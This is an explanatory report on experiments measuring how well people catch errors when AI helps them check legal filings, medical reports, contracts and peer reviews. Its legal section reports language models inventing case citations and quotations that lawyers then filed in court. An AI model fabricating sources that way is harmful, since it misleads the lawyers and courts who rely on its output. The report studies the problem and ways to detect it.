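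An AI reader can also introduce mistakes, through a false alarm that a clinician believes or an all-clear that stops them from looking further. False alarms misled the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm experiment. They seem to have been a minor problem at Penda, since the experts considered few of the red alerts unsafe or inappropriate.

However, the size of the effects doesn't support the pattern. Biro's doctors caught about a third of the errors in the AI drafts, whereas AI Consult reduced clinicians' treatment errors by only about an eighth. These figures measure different things, because Biro chose four errors, while the physicians rating Penda's records counted every shortcoming they considered clinically meaningful. Penda's figure is also a reduction relative to similar clinicians without AI, and Biro's simulation had no group without AI.

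In the later trial, AI Consult cost about 4 US cents per patient to run, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it. Having AI read everything that clinicians write is therefore affordable. In the simulation of drafted notes, however, clinicians took 4.5 minutes to edit each note, so reading AI drafts with full attention could use up the time that the drafts were meant to save.

A direct test would give the same cases to three groups of clinicians. The first group would write the reply or treatment plan and have AI review it, the second would review what AI wrote, and the third would work alone. Researchers would then count the remaining errors and the minutes spent. None of the trials described here makes this comparison, although *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed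 studies in the field published between January 2022 and September 2025.

Such a test should also vary whether the clinician or the AI goes first. AI Consult responds after the clinician has entered a decision, whereas a drafted message arrives before the doctor has thought about the reply. Tufano and colleagues suggested an order like AI Consult's for code review, with the AI's comments appearing only after the developer has finished. Rajpurkar goes further and proposes dividing the cases, so that the AI reads the scans on which it is confident and clinicians read the rest, seeing its opinion only when they are unsure.

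## Does AI help lawyers check documents as much as it helps them draft?

In randomised trials, AI has cut the time law students need for most drafting tasks by a tenth to a third, and newer tools also improve quality. In a 2026 experiment on checking court files, AI saved students a similar share of time, and they also made fewer mistakes. But the task suited AI unusually well, because students could settle most points by finding a line or a table in the file. Outside experiments, lawyers keep filing briefs that cite cases AI has invented, although looking up a case is one of the easiest checks in legal work.

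### Drafting with AI

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomised trial in the summer of 2023 and reported it in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sixty law students each completed four tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without. The researchers graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

| Task | Average grade without AI (out of 4) | With GPT-4 | Minutes without AI | With GPT-4 | Time saved |
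|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to start a lawsuit | 3.14 | 3.31 | 161 | 122 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | 70 | 48 | 32% |
| Employee handbook section | 3.20 | 3.26 | 37 | 29 | 21% |
| Memo to a client | 2.92 | 2.85 | 244 | 216 | 12% |

All four time savings were statistically significant, but only the contracts had a significantly better grade.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools with 127 students. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, according to Michigan Law (2025). LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the results from the working paper:

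| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved (five of six tasks) | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Gain in quality (four of six tasks) | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Hallucinations in all the submitted work | 11 | 3 |

The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the tasks. A 37% time saving would raise output per hour by only 59%, so this measure must also count higher quality as higher output.

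The gains in quality were mostly in clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, except that o1-preview improved accuracy on a task in which students analysed a single document supplied by the researchers.

Students using Vincent AI submitted about as many hallucinations as students without AI, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Students using o1-preview submitted 11 hallucinations across roughly 250 assignments. These counts include only errors left in the submitted work, so they don't show how many hallucinations students noticed and removed.

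A 2026 trial by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, tested both drafting and revising. About 100 students first wrote a memo summarising the law in a packet of sources. Those with AI produced work 50% to 70% better, and they took about 61 minutes on average, compared with 70 for those without it, according to an exchange with one of the researchers on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026). Everyone then wrote a second memo without AI, applying the law to a client's problem, and afterwards had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

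Revising with AI often improved the weaker memos, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Part of this pattern may be due to chance, since unusually high grades tend to fall when work is graded again and unusually low ones tend to rise. No group revised without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the change AI caused. Still, the same students' work gives no sign that AI helped as much with revising as with the first draft.

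### Checking default judgments

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant a default judgment, and the plaintiff wins without a contest. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. Court staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year, spending about four minutes on each. If they overlook a defect in the creditor's papers, usually no opponent is there to point it out.

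Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a company that buys old debts (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. In another 10% the judgment should have been smaller, and in 32% the company should have had to correct its papers first.

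Working with the court, they built an assistant that checks seven requirements. For each one, a language model (GPT-4.1) retrieves the relevant pages and copies out passages that bear on the question. The software discards any passage it can't find in the original file. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, citing the remaining passages. A reviewer can open the cited page to see the passage in context.

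In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to 10 minutes per case. Students randomly assigned to use the AI assistant did half of the reviews. The case files averaged about 55 pages, and their errors were natural, not planted. Three research assistants had judged each case beforehand, and their majority view counted as the correct answer.

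| What the reviewer had to confirm | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last payment was recent enough for the company to sue | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Evidence supports the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Evidence supports each later sale of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% (not significant) |
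| A contract or statement shows that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% (not significant) |
| Someone who knows the records signed a sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| The company is not asking for more than its complaint did | 90% | 91% | 24% |

Averaged over the requirements, students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and, in relative terms, 6.0% more accurate. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, so students made just over half as many mistakes.

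The study's accuracy, precision and catch rates together imply the following totals for the 1,428 decisions in each group:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Catch rate | 75% | 84% |
| False alarms | 145 | 77 |
| Precision | 32% | 49% |

The students with AI made 76 fewer mistakes, including 68 fewer false alarms. People often complain that AI code reviewers raise false alarms, but here the AI helped the students avoid them.

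The citations are a likely reason. Without them, students have to search the file for details such as the date of the last payment, and they will reject a valid case if they miss one. With a citation, they only have to read the passage and decide whether it supports the recommendation. Citations are less useful when the assistant reports that evidence is missing, because no quotation can prove that. Students must then either trust the assistant or search the file themselves.

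Citations also help less when checking a requirement takes reasoning as well as searching. A reviewer has to follow a debt through a series of sales to confirm who owns it. Students found three of the six defects of this kind with or without AI.

An earlier experiment also suggests that directing readers to the original text helps. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints with either AI highlighting or AI summaries. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

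The evidence that AI helped students catch more defects is weaker than the evidence on false alarms. Six of the eight additional catches involved one requirement, that the company not ask for more than it had in its complaint. Worledge and colleagues warn that some of these differences come from only one or two cases.

This weakness matters because the court seldom rejects a case, so reducing false alarms would help it little. In a sample of 92 requests, it rejected none on the audited requirements, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. On defects this serious, students made the right decision 8 times out of 11 without AI and 9 times out of 11 with it. The assistant might make more difference to court staff, who have less time per case than the students and no explicit checklist. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which could test this.

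Students with the assistant were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance. They corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but accepted some in cases that unaided students judged correctly.

If the higher catch rate is real, AI helped these reviewers enough to meet even the strict standard, which requires that the number of missed errors not rise as output grows. A reviewer who spends 25.9% less time per case can handle 35% more cases in the same time. With 35% more defects to find, students would miss about 30 without AI but only 19 with it, compared with 22 without AI at the original volume. The number of cases may well grow, since debt buyers can use AI to file more lawsuits.

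### Reviewing contracts

Checking a contract is harder to reduce to a checklist, because a clause can be clear and still be bad for the client. Much of the research tests AI alone, without lawyers. For example, *ContractEval* (2025) compares how well 19 models find 41 kinds of legal risk.

*XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) tests a Japanese legal model on both drafting and review. When drafting contracts, the model scored 0.829 for carrying out the terms it was given. When reviewing clauses, it raised only 24% of the points on a checklist based on official commentary. The scores are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder review is. But it probably matters that the drafting instructions list what the contract must contain, while a reviewer has to work out which problems to look for.

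There is less evidence on lawyers who review contracts with AI. In *ContraVis* (2026), three experts tried a tool that displays contradictory passages of a contract side by side. All three found it useful for inspecting possible contradictions, but only one said they would use it in their own work. The study did not measure how many contradictions they would have found without it.

Researchers could plant errors in documents to measure how much AI helps lawyers check them. To train the Japanese model, its developers inserted 26 kinds of one-sided terms, such as unlimited liability for one party, into 322 sound clauses. Researchers could give similar clauses to lawyers with and without AI and compare how many of the one-sided terms each group catches.

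### Invented citations in court

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

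Most of the filings come from people representing themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases in the database in October. Of these, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Opponents often find the errors because they have good reason to read the other side's citations closely. Folsom's *Bogus AI-Generated Case Citations* describes a case in which the defendants objected to several citations, and the judge read the sources and confirmed the objections. Judges also find invented cases themselves, and some complain that this distracts them from the dispute they must decide (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025).

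Many of the lawyers in these cases of failed checking probably never checked the citations at all. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the defendants said that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying its citations, then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

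The database can't show how often lawyers fail to catch citations invented by AI, because it leaves out those that lawyers removed before filing and those that nobody noticed in filings. It includes a detected case only if a court discussed the problem in a decision that Charlotin then found.

Changes in the count are ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 filings contain invented citations one year and courts expose 30% of those filings. If the number of such filings falls by 40% the next year, to 600, but courts expose half of them, the count is 300 both years.

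The count has started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," and credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If he is right about the cause, we can't tell much from the decline about whether lawyers check more carefully. Some of it could also come from delays in finding decisions, or from judges who no longer think every invented case deserves a written comment.

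An audit of all citations, including those nobody has questioned, would give a better estimate. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) did this for science, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, and found that screening by preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of such errors. A similar audit of court filings looks feasible. The non-profit Free Law Project has a service that can check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its collection, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Researchers would still have to investigate unmatched citations, since some would refer to real cases missing from the collection.

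### Cheap and expensive checks

Software can look up whether a case exists without a lawyer's help. In Gan's formula for the share of output that gets checked, this lookup falls in the part that mechanical tests can cover at any volume. Courts or law firms could therefore stop most invented cases by running it on every brief, without relying on busy people to remember it.

It takes longer to confirm that a real case supports the point a lawyer cites it for, because someone has to read the case, or at least the relevant passage. A tool that quotes the passage can speed this up, as it did with the debt files, although a sentence can mean something different in context. Errors about what a case says may be replacing the more obvious ones. A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless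 Struggle*).

A lawyer must also know whether a later court has overturned the decision. Commercial databases called citators track this, but they require a paid subscription.

As in other kinds of work, omissions are the errors that take the most effort to find. A brief may omit a controlling authority (a decision the court must follow) even though every case it cites is real and accurately described. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from earlier filings or conceded points unnecessarily. A reviewer has to know the client's case to notice these errors.

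AI can help by searching for authority that a brief has left out, and the lawyer can read any decision it finds and judge whether it applies. But if it finds nothing, the lawyer can't easily tell whether the brief is complete or the search was poor. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* explains that such searches are difficult because judges build up the law over time through their opinions, so even identifying the relevant documents can take legal judgment.

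In a contested case, the opposing lawyer has a strong incentive to find what a brief leaves out. A debtor who never responds to a lawsuit has no lawyer doing this, so the court must find any omissions itself.

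## Does AI help people proofread and referee as much as it helps them write?

A proofreader looks for mistakes in a finished text, such as misspellings, wrong numbers and contradictions. A referee, or peer reviewer, reads a research paper for a journal or conference and judges whether it is sound enough to publish.

In a 2023 experiment, ChatGPT cut the time professionals needed to write short business documents by 40%. Language models have also become good at proofreading. In several tests on radiology reports, they found about as many errors as radiologists did, or more, and worked faster. But few researchers have measured how many errors people find with a model's help. The largest trial of AI in peer review tested whether it made reviews clearer, which is closer to helping people write than to helping them find errors.

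### Spell-checkers

Word processors could check text long before they could draft it. In 2005, Dennis Galletta and colleagues published an experiment in which 65 students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 students and off for 28. The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker writers by their scores on standardised admission tests.

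The letter contained 15 test items. Five were errors that Word underlined, and five were errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The other five were correct passages that Word underlined anyway. In "Multiple regression was run", for example, Word suggested changing "regression" to "regressions". If the user accepted, Word then suggested changing "was" to "were". Accepting both changes produced a grammatical sentence with a different meaning.

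| Effect of turning the checker on | Stronger writers | Weaker writers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that Word underlined | Fewer left in the letter | Far fewer left, about the same as stronger writers |
| Errors that Word missed | About twice as many left | More left |
| Correct passages that Word underlined | Many more spoiled | Many more spoiled |

The false alarms misled both groups, who "corrected" text that was already right. Word also missed some errors. Without the checker, the stronger writers found many more of these than the weaker writers did, but with it they lost that advantage. Galletta and colleagues suspect that these writers stopped searching wherever Word had drawn no wavy line.

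The letter was a hard test for the checker. The researchers used equal numbers of each type of trap, so Word's catch rate and precision were both 50% by design. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that, among 33 undergraduates, stronger writers averaged 5 errors in total without the checker and 16 with it, while weaker writers averaged 12.3 and 17. The totals would have been much better for a letter full of ordinary typing errors. But Word was a weak grammar checker at the time, and caught only 6 of the 20 most common grammar errors in a test that Galletta and colleagues cite.

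### Writing with ChatGPT

In early 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Half of them could use ChatGPT for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

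People without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average, and those with it took 11 minutes less. The quality of the texts rose by 18%.

People with ChatGPT spent very little of their remaining time checking. A third said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who said they had edited the text were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting it in, and most of their changes were superficial. People who were active for longer after pasting got no better grades, and the texts ChatGPT users submitted scored no higher than its raw output.

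Editing may have made so little difference because the tasks did not require accurate facts. Noy and Zhang expected fact-checking to reduce the time saved in real jobs. If each text had needed a five-minute check, the saving would have fallen from 40% to about 22%. Later trials of legal drafting and doctors' notes, which have to be accurate, mostly found smaller savings, even with newer models.

The experiment also gives some evidence of how people use AI on a text they have already finished. Some participants with ChatGPT got their text from the first task back and could use ChatGPT to improve it. Of these, 19% replaced their text with ChatGPT's and 17% used it to edit their own, whereas 80% of the ChatGPT group had used it to write the second text. People had less reason to open the tool once the work was done, so the lower use doesn't show that they thought it was bad at editing.

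### Radiologists and language models as proofreaders

A radiology report describes what a scan shows (the findings) and then gives a conclusion (the impression). Junior doctors often write the first draft, and a senior colleague reads it before it is final. Researchers have used these reports to compare human proofreaders with language models.

In a 2024 study by Gertz and colleagues, GPT-4 and six radiologists checked 200 reports for errors. Half of the reports contained planted errors, 150 in all, according to the Radiological Society of North America. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) reports that GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, senior radiologists 89.3%, and less senior radiologists 80.0%. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, and the fastest radiologist took 25.1 seconds.

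Other researchers have since made similar comparisons. Kim, Kim and colleagues planted errors in reports on head scans for *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (2025). Shen, Wu and colleagues planted errors in emergency department reports for *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026). Zhou, Wei and colleagues, in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (2026), and Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026), used errors that radiologists had made in their daily work. The table's figures for the head scans come from AuntMinnie, a radiology news site.

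| Study | Errors | Catch rate, AI | Catch rate, people | Seconds per report, AI | Seconds per report, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Planted (factual errors only) | 89% | 33–69% | 16 | 82–121 |
| Shen, Wu and colleagues | Planted | 84% | 52–94% | 92 | 109 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Natural | 83% | 78–80% | Not compared here | Not compared here |
| Wang and colleagues | Natural | 96% | 45–67% | 6 | 56–68 |

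The largest gap, in the last row, overstates how much the radiologists overlooked. They had to assign every error to one of five categories, and an error they noticed but miscategorized counted as missed. They also worked without the scans, which they would have in practice. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the winning model, DeepSeek-R1, had helped find errors for the answer key. A senior radiologist made the final decisions, but the key may still lack errors that only a person would have noticed.

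Still, the results leave little doubt that models can find many errors that busy radiologists overlook. Wang and colleagues examined 95,582 reports from one hospital, where senior radiologists routinely review junior radiologists' reports. Errors remained in 4.6% of the reports examined.

### False alarms when errors are rare

In most of these comparisons, at least half of the reports contained errors. Few reports do in ordinary work, so a smaller share of flags are correct. When Kim and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 10,000 reports that physicians had considered free of errors, it found 96 errors, but only 5% of its flags were correct, according to AuntMinnie. That implies about 1,800 false alarms.

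Asking a model to check its own warnings reduces false alarms. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 reports. With a single prompt, the model flagged 192 reports with a precision of 6.3%. In a second version, the model extracted the relevant parts of each report, looked for errors, and then tried to remove false alarms. That version flagged 88 reports with a precision of 15.9% and found about as many real errors.

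Even a tool with low precision can save a proofreader time. If a radiologist needs a minute to read each report, rereading all 1,000 would take almost 17 hours. Rereading only the 192 flagged reports would take just over three hours and uncover about 12 errors. With the better version, the radiologist would find about 14 in an hour and a half. But if nobody would otherwise have reread the reports, checking the flagged ones is extra work.

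Newer tests have found much higher precision. Shen, Wu and colleagues confirmed 117 errors and had about 90 false alarms on 800 real emergency reports, a precision of 56.5%. Wang and colleagues reached 90%. The increase is probably due partly to better models and partly to how errors were defined. Wang's team counted misspellings and misnumbered conclusions, which made errors more common and each warning more likely to be right.

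### Radiologists who use a proofreading tool

These studies compare people with models, so they don't measure how many errors a radiologist finds with a model's help. In an editorial described in AuntMinnie's *LLMs may boost error detection in x-ray reports*, Cristina Marrocchio and Nicola Sverzellati point out that nobody had shown that the models lower error rates in daily practice or reduce the time radiologists spend proofreading.

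Pan, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *RadCLARE*, compare error rates before and after their hospital in Wuhan, China, installed a tool that checks radiology reports. The tool checks each report a few seconds after the radiologist submits it and shows a pop-up if it finds a mistake. It uses BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model than GPT-4. In the year before the tool was installed, 4.19% of 571,264 reports contained an error. Over the following 16 months, 0.85% of 873,030 reports did.

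The hospital did not randomise who got the tool, so other changes may have contributed. How the hospital counted errors is a bigger concern. Nobody could have proofread 1.4 million reports by hand, so software presumably counted the errors. If it was the same tool, every correction a radiologist made in response to a warning would automatically lower the count, and errors the tool can't detect would be missing from both figures.

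A test on 1,000 reports gives an idea of how much this could matter. Radiologists found 506 errors in them, of which the tool caught 86.4%. (An error rate near 4% would mean about 40 errors in 1,000 ordinary reports, so either this sample had unusually many errors or the main count missed most errors.) Suppose the tool also missed 13.6% of all errors in daily use, and radiologists caught the same number of those as before. Ignoring false alarms, the true error rate would then have fallen from about 4.9% to 1.5%. That 69% drop is still large, though smaller than the reported 80%. But the spell-checker experiment suggests that radiologists might now look less carefully for errors the tool doesn't flag.

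### Surface errors, errors of fact and errors of reasoning

How much a proofreading tool can help depends on what a reader must know to recognise the error. A reader can see a surface error, such as a misspelling or a stray word, in the sentence itself. To recognise a factual error, such as "left" for "right" or centimetres for millimetres, they need something to compare the statement with. To recognise an error of reasoning, they have to follow the argument from the evidence to the conclusion.

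The best evidence that AI helps people check work concerns surface errors. In the Wuhan hospital, nearly all of the recorded errors were spelling mistakes, and their rate fell by 79%. But models find some kinds of surface error better than others. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 caught 93% of wrong words, compared with 74% for senior radiologists. It caught only 53% of passages that didn't belong in the report, compared with 84% for junior radiologists. The test included only 27 wrong words and 19 misplaced passages.

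Models also do well on errors of fact if the report contradicts itself, for example by placing a fracture in the left hand in one sentence and the right hand in another. DeepSeek-R1 caught 97% of mistakes about location. In Wuhan, the rate of left-right confusions fell by 62%, from about 6 to 2 per 10,000 reports. But if a report consistently says "left" and the scan shows the right side, a model that reads only the text can't detect the error. Wang and colleagues excluded such errors from their study.

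A tool that also analyzes the scan could find them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test of one on 898 reports that a commercial program had flagged, mostly wrongly, for left-right confusion. A newer AI system judged 97.4% of them correctly from the text alone and 98.3% when it could also query the image. The gain was small, but a text-reading program had selected all of these reports, and the image matters most when the text gives no hint of a problem. Similarly, someone checking facts in an article needs the article's sources as well as an AI's verdict.

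The results for errors of reasoning vary most. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the model identified 94% of what they call interpretive errors, such as an impression that contradicts the findings, while the three radiologists identified between 51% and 62%. Its precision on outright contradictions was 75%, lower than on other errors. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, planted four kinds of error in 256 reports, one error per copy:

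| Planted error | Example | GPT-4.1's catch rate, by type of scan |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable recommendation | An urgent scan after normal findings | 72–85% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | "Progressive" cancer where the findings show a stable one | 71–89% |
| Wrong location | A brain lesion on the wrong side | 49–82% |
| Physical impossibility | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 34–48% |

Any radiologist would notice the metal calcifications at once. A likely reason the model had trouble with them is that nothing else in the report contradicts them, so recognizing the error requires knowledge of the body. An urgent scan after normal findings, by contrast, contradicts the sentence before it. The researchers used a basic prompt and a model from April 2025, so current models may do much better. They also gave the models no error-free reports, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

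### Help for referees

Referees look mainly for errors of reasoning, because they must judge whether an experiment or proof supports its conclusion, while proofreaders can often just compare one sentence with another. Referees also have more to read. Submissions to ICLR, the machine learning conference, rose by 47% in 2024 and by another 61% in 2025, to 11,603 papers.

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, ran a randomised trial at the 2025 conference. For about half of the 44,831 reviews, an AI system read the paper and the review, then posted private suggestions an hour after the referee submitted the review. Referees could ignore the suggestions. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted them, a third merged the drafts, a fourth removed mistaken or petty suggestions, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The system withheld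 the result if it failed automatic tests twice. Processing each review took about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

| | Reviews without AI feedback | Reviews selected for AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Referees who revised their review | 9.4% | 26.6% (of those who received feedback) |
| Words added to the review, on average | 7 | 21 |
| Length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
| Referees who changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |

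Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But those reviews came from referees who had adopted most of the suggestions they received, while referees across the whole trial adopted 17.7% of suggestions.

The feedback evidently improved some reviews, but Thakkar and colleagues did not design the system to find errors in papers. Its feedback was mostly meant to make referees' vague complaints more specific, and it never included new points to raise. It could also correct a false alarm by pointing a referee to a passage that already addressed their question. One referee who had asked about performance on Llama, a language model, learned that the paper included those results and asked about a newer version of the model instead. Such corrections were rare, because the system had to be certain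 and quote the passage. Papers in the feedback group were accepted slightly more often (32.3% against 30.8%), but the difference could be due to chance, and acceptance rates are a poor measure of how many errors referees found.

AI can also look for errors in a paper. The checker built by Bianchi and colleagues and the best system in Litvak's test found most of the planted errors, but both worked without a human. A referee would still have to confirm each reported error, which in a long proof or statistical analysis can take nearly as much work as finding it. Authors may be better able to use a list of possible errors, since they know the work and can correct it before anyone else reads it. No study seems to have compared how many planted errors referees catch with and without an AI's list.

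STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules instead of waiting for better tools. Its program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. If the same referees spent the same total time on them, each paper would get less than half as much time as before.

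The experimental rules limit each person to five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Authors and referees may use AI, but each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The video gives authors a reason to understand their own paper before asking a referee to read it, much as the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed wanted programmers to review their own code first. It doesn't show that a proof is correct, and a machine-checked proof would be better evidence of that.

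## Why do assisted checkers miss errors, and which kinds of help change that?

In many experiments, people who use AI to check work find roughly the errors the AI finds and miss the rest. This is partly because they tend to accept a wrong verdict from the AI once they have seen it. They also pay less attention when errors are rare, overlook the same things as the AI, know less about work they did not produce, and skip checks that take nearly as long as doing the task again.

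In experiments on fact-checking and on reporting illegal posts, people caught more of the AI's mistakes when it gave them only evidence or arguments than when it also gave them a single verdict. But where the AI is more accurate than people, an organisation may gain more by letting it decide the cases where its confidence is high.

### Explanations that a person can check

A person who sees an AI's verdict first may anchor on it, staying close to that verdict even when there are good reasons to move away. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation of its answer helps with a decision only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. Explanations that do this could help people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

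Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Many other puzzles are also easier to check than to solve. Finding a way to colour a network with three colours so that no two neighbours match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once.

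A drawn path is more useful for confirming that a maze has a solution than for confirming that it has none, though. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the maze may still have another path that works. And if the AI reports that there is no path, it has nothing to draw.

Most AI explanations, unlike the path through the maze, don't let the reader check the answer. A typical one highlights the words that most influenced the AI's verdict that a hotel review is fake. The reader learns how the AI reached its verdict, but still can't tell whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld argue that for checking the verdict, it hardly matters whether the explanation describes the AI's reasoning accurately, although it may matter to an engineer debugging the system.

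Researchers compared 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, they judged that the AI's explanation let people verify its answer, and in all five, people with AI beat both unaided people and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, people with AI did not beat both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without the explanation, when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

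The results match the theory perfectly, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. The five successful tasks, which include trivia questions and mazes, also have clearer answers than tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. An experiment that keeps the task the same and changes only what the AI shows is a better test.

### Evidence without a verdict

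Jain and colleagues ran such an experiment. Their fact-checking AI split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers could show people some of these steps and hide others. They tested nine versions, each with a separate group of about 70 online workers, and a tenth group worked without help.

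The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The AI was correct on 60.5% of them, and unaided people were correct on 69.3%.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided) |
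| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| All of these and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |

People who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict, with or without the confidence score, did best when the AI was right but lost much of that benefit when it was wrong. Quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict were the only help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. Showing arguments for two opposing verdicts made no clear difference. Because the researchers compared nine versions, the one success could have been luck. They tested quotations again with 264 people, some of whom had taken part before, and accuracy was 75.1%.

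The quotations probably helped because a reader can judge them directly. They may also be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. The law students who checked default judgments saw a recommendation as well as quotations, and sometimes accepted the recommendation when it was wrong. Hiding it might have prevented some of those mistakes but slowed the students down somewhat.

The benefit did not last into a third round of experiments. By then the online workers had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than having no help. A company that tests a tool on new staff may therefore get a result that doesn't hold for the same staff a few months later.

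### Arguments and alternatives

An AI can also give people several answers to choose from. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reports of illegal content. European law lets users report illegal posts to a platform, but they must explain why a post is illegal, and few users know the law.

The researchers showed 450 people in Germany a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and asked them to choose the legal provision that each illegal post broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one provision highlighted with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. The researchers deliberately made the AI help right on one illegal post and wrong on the other.

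| | One highlighted provision | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

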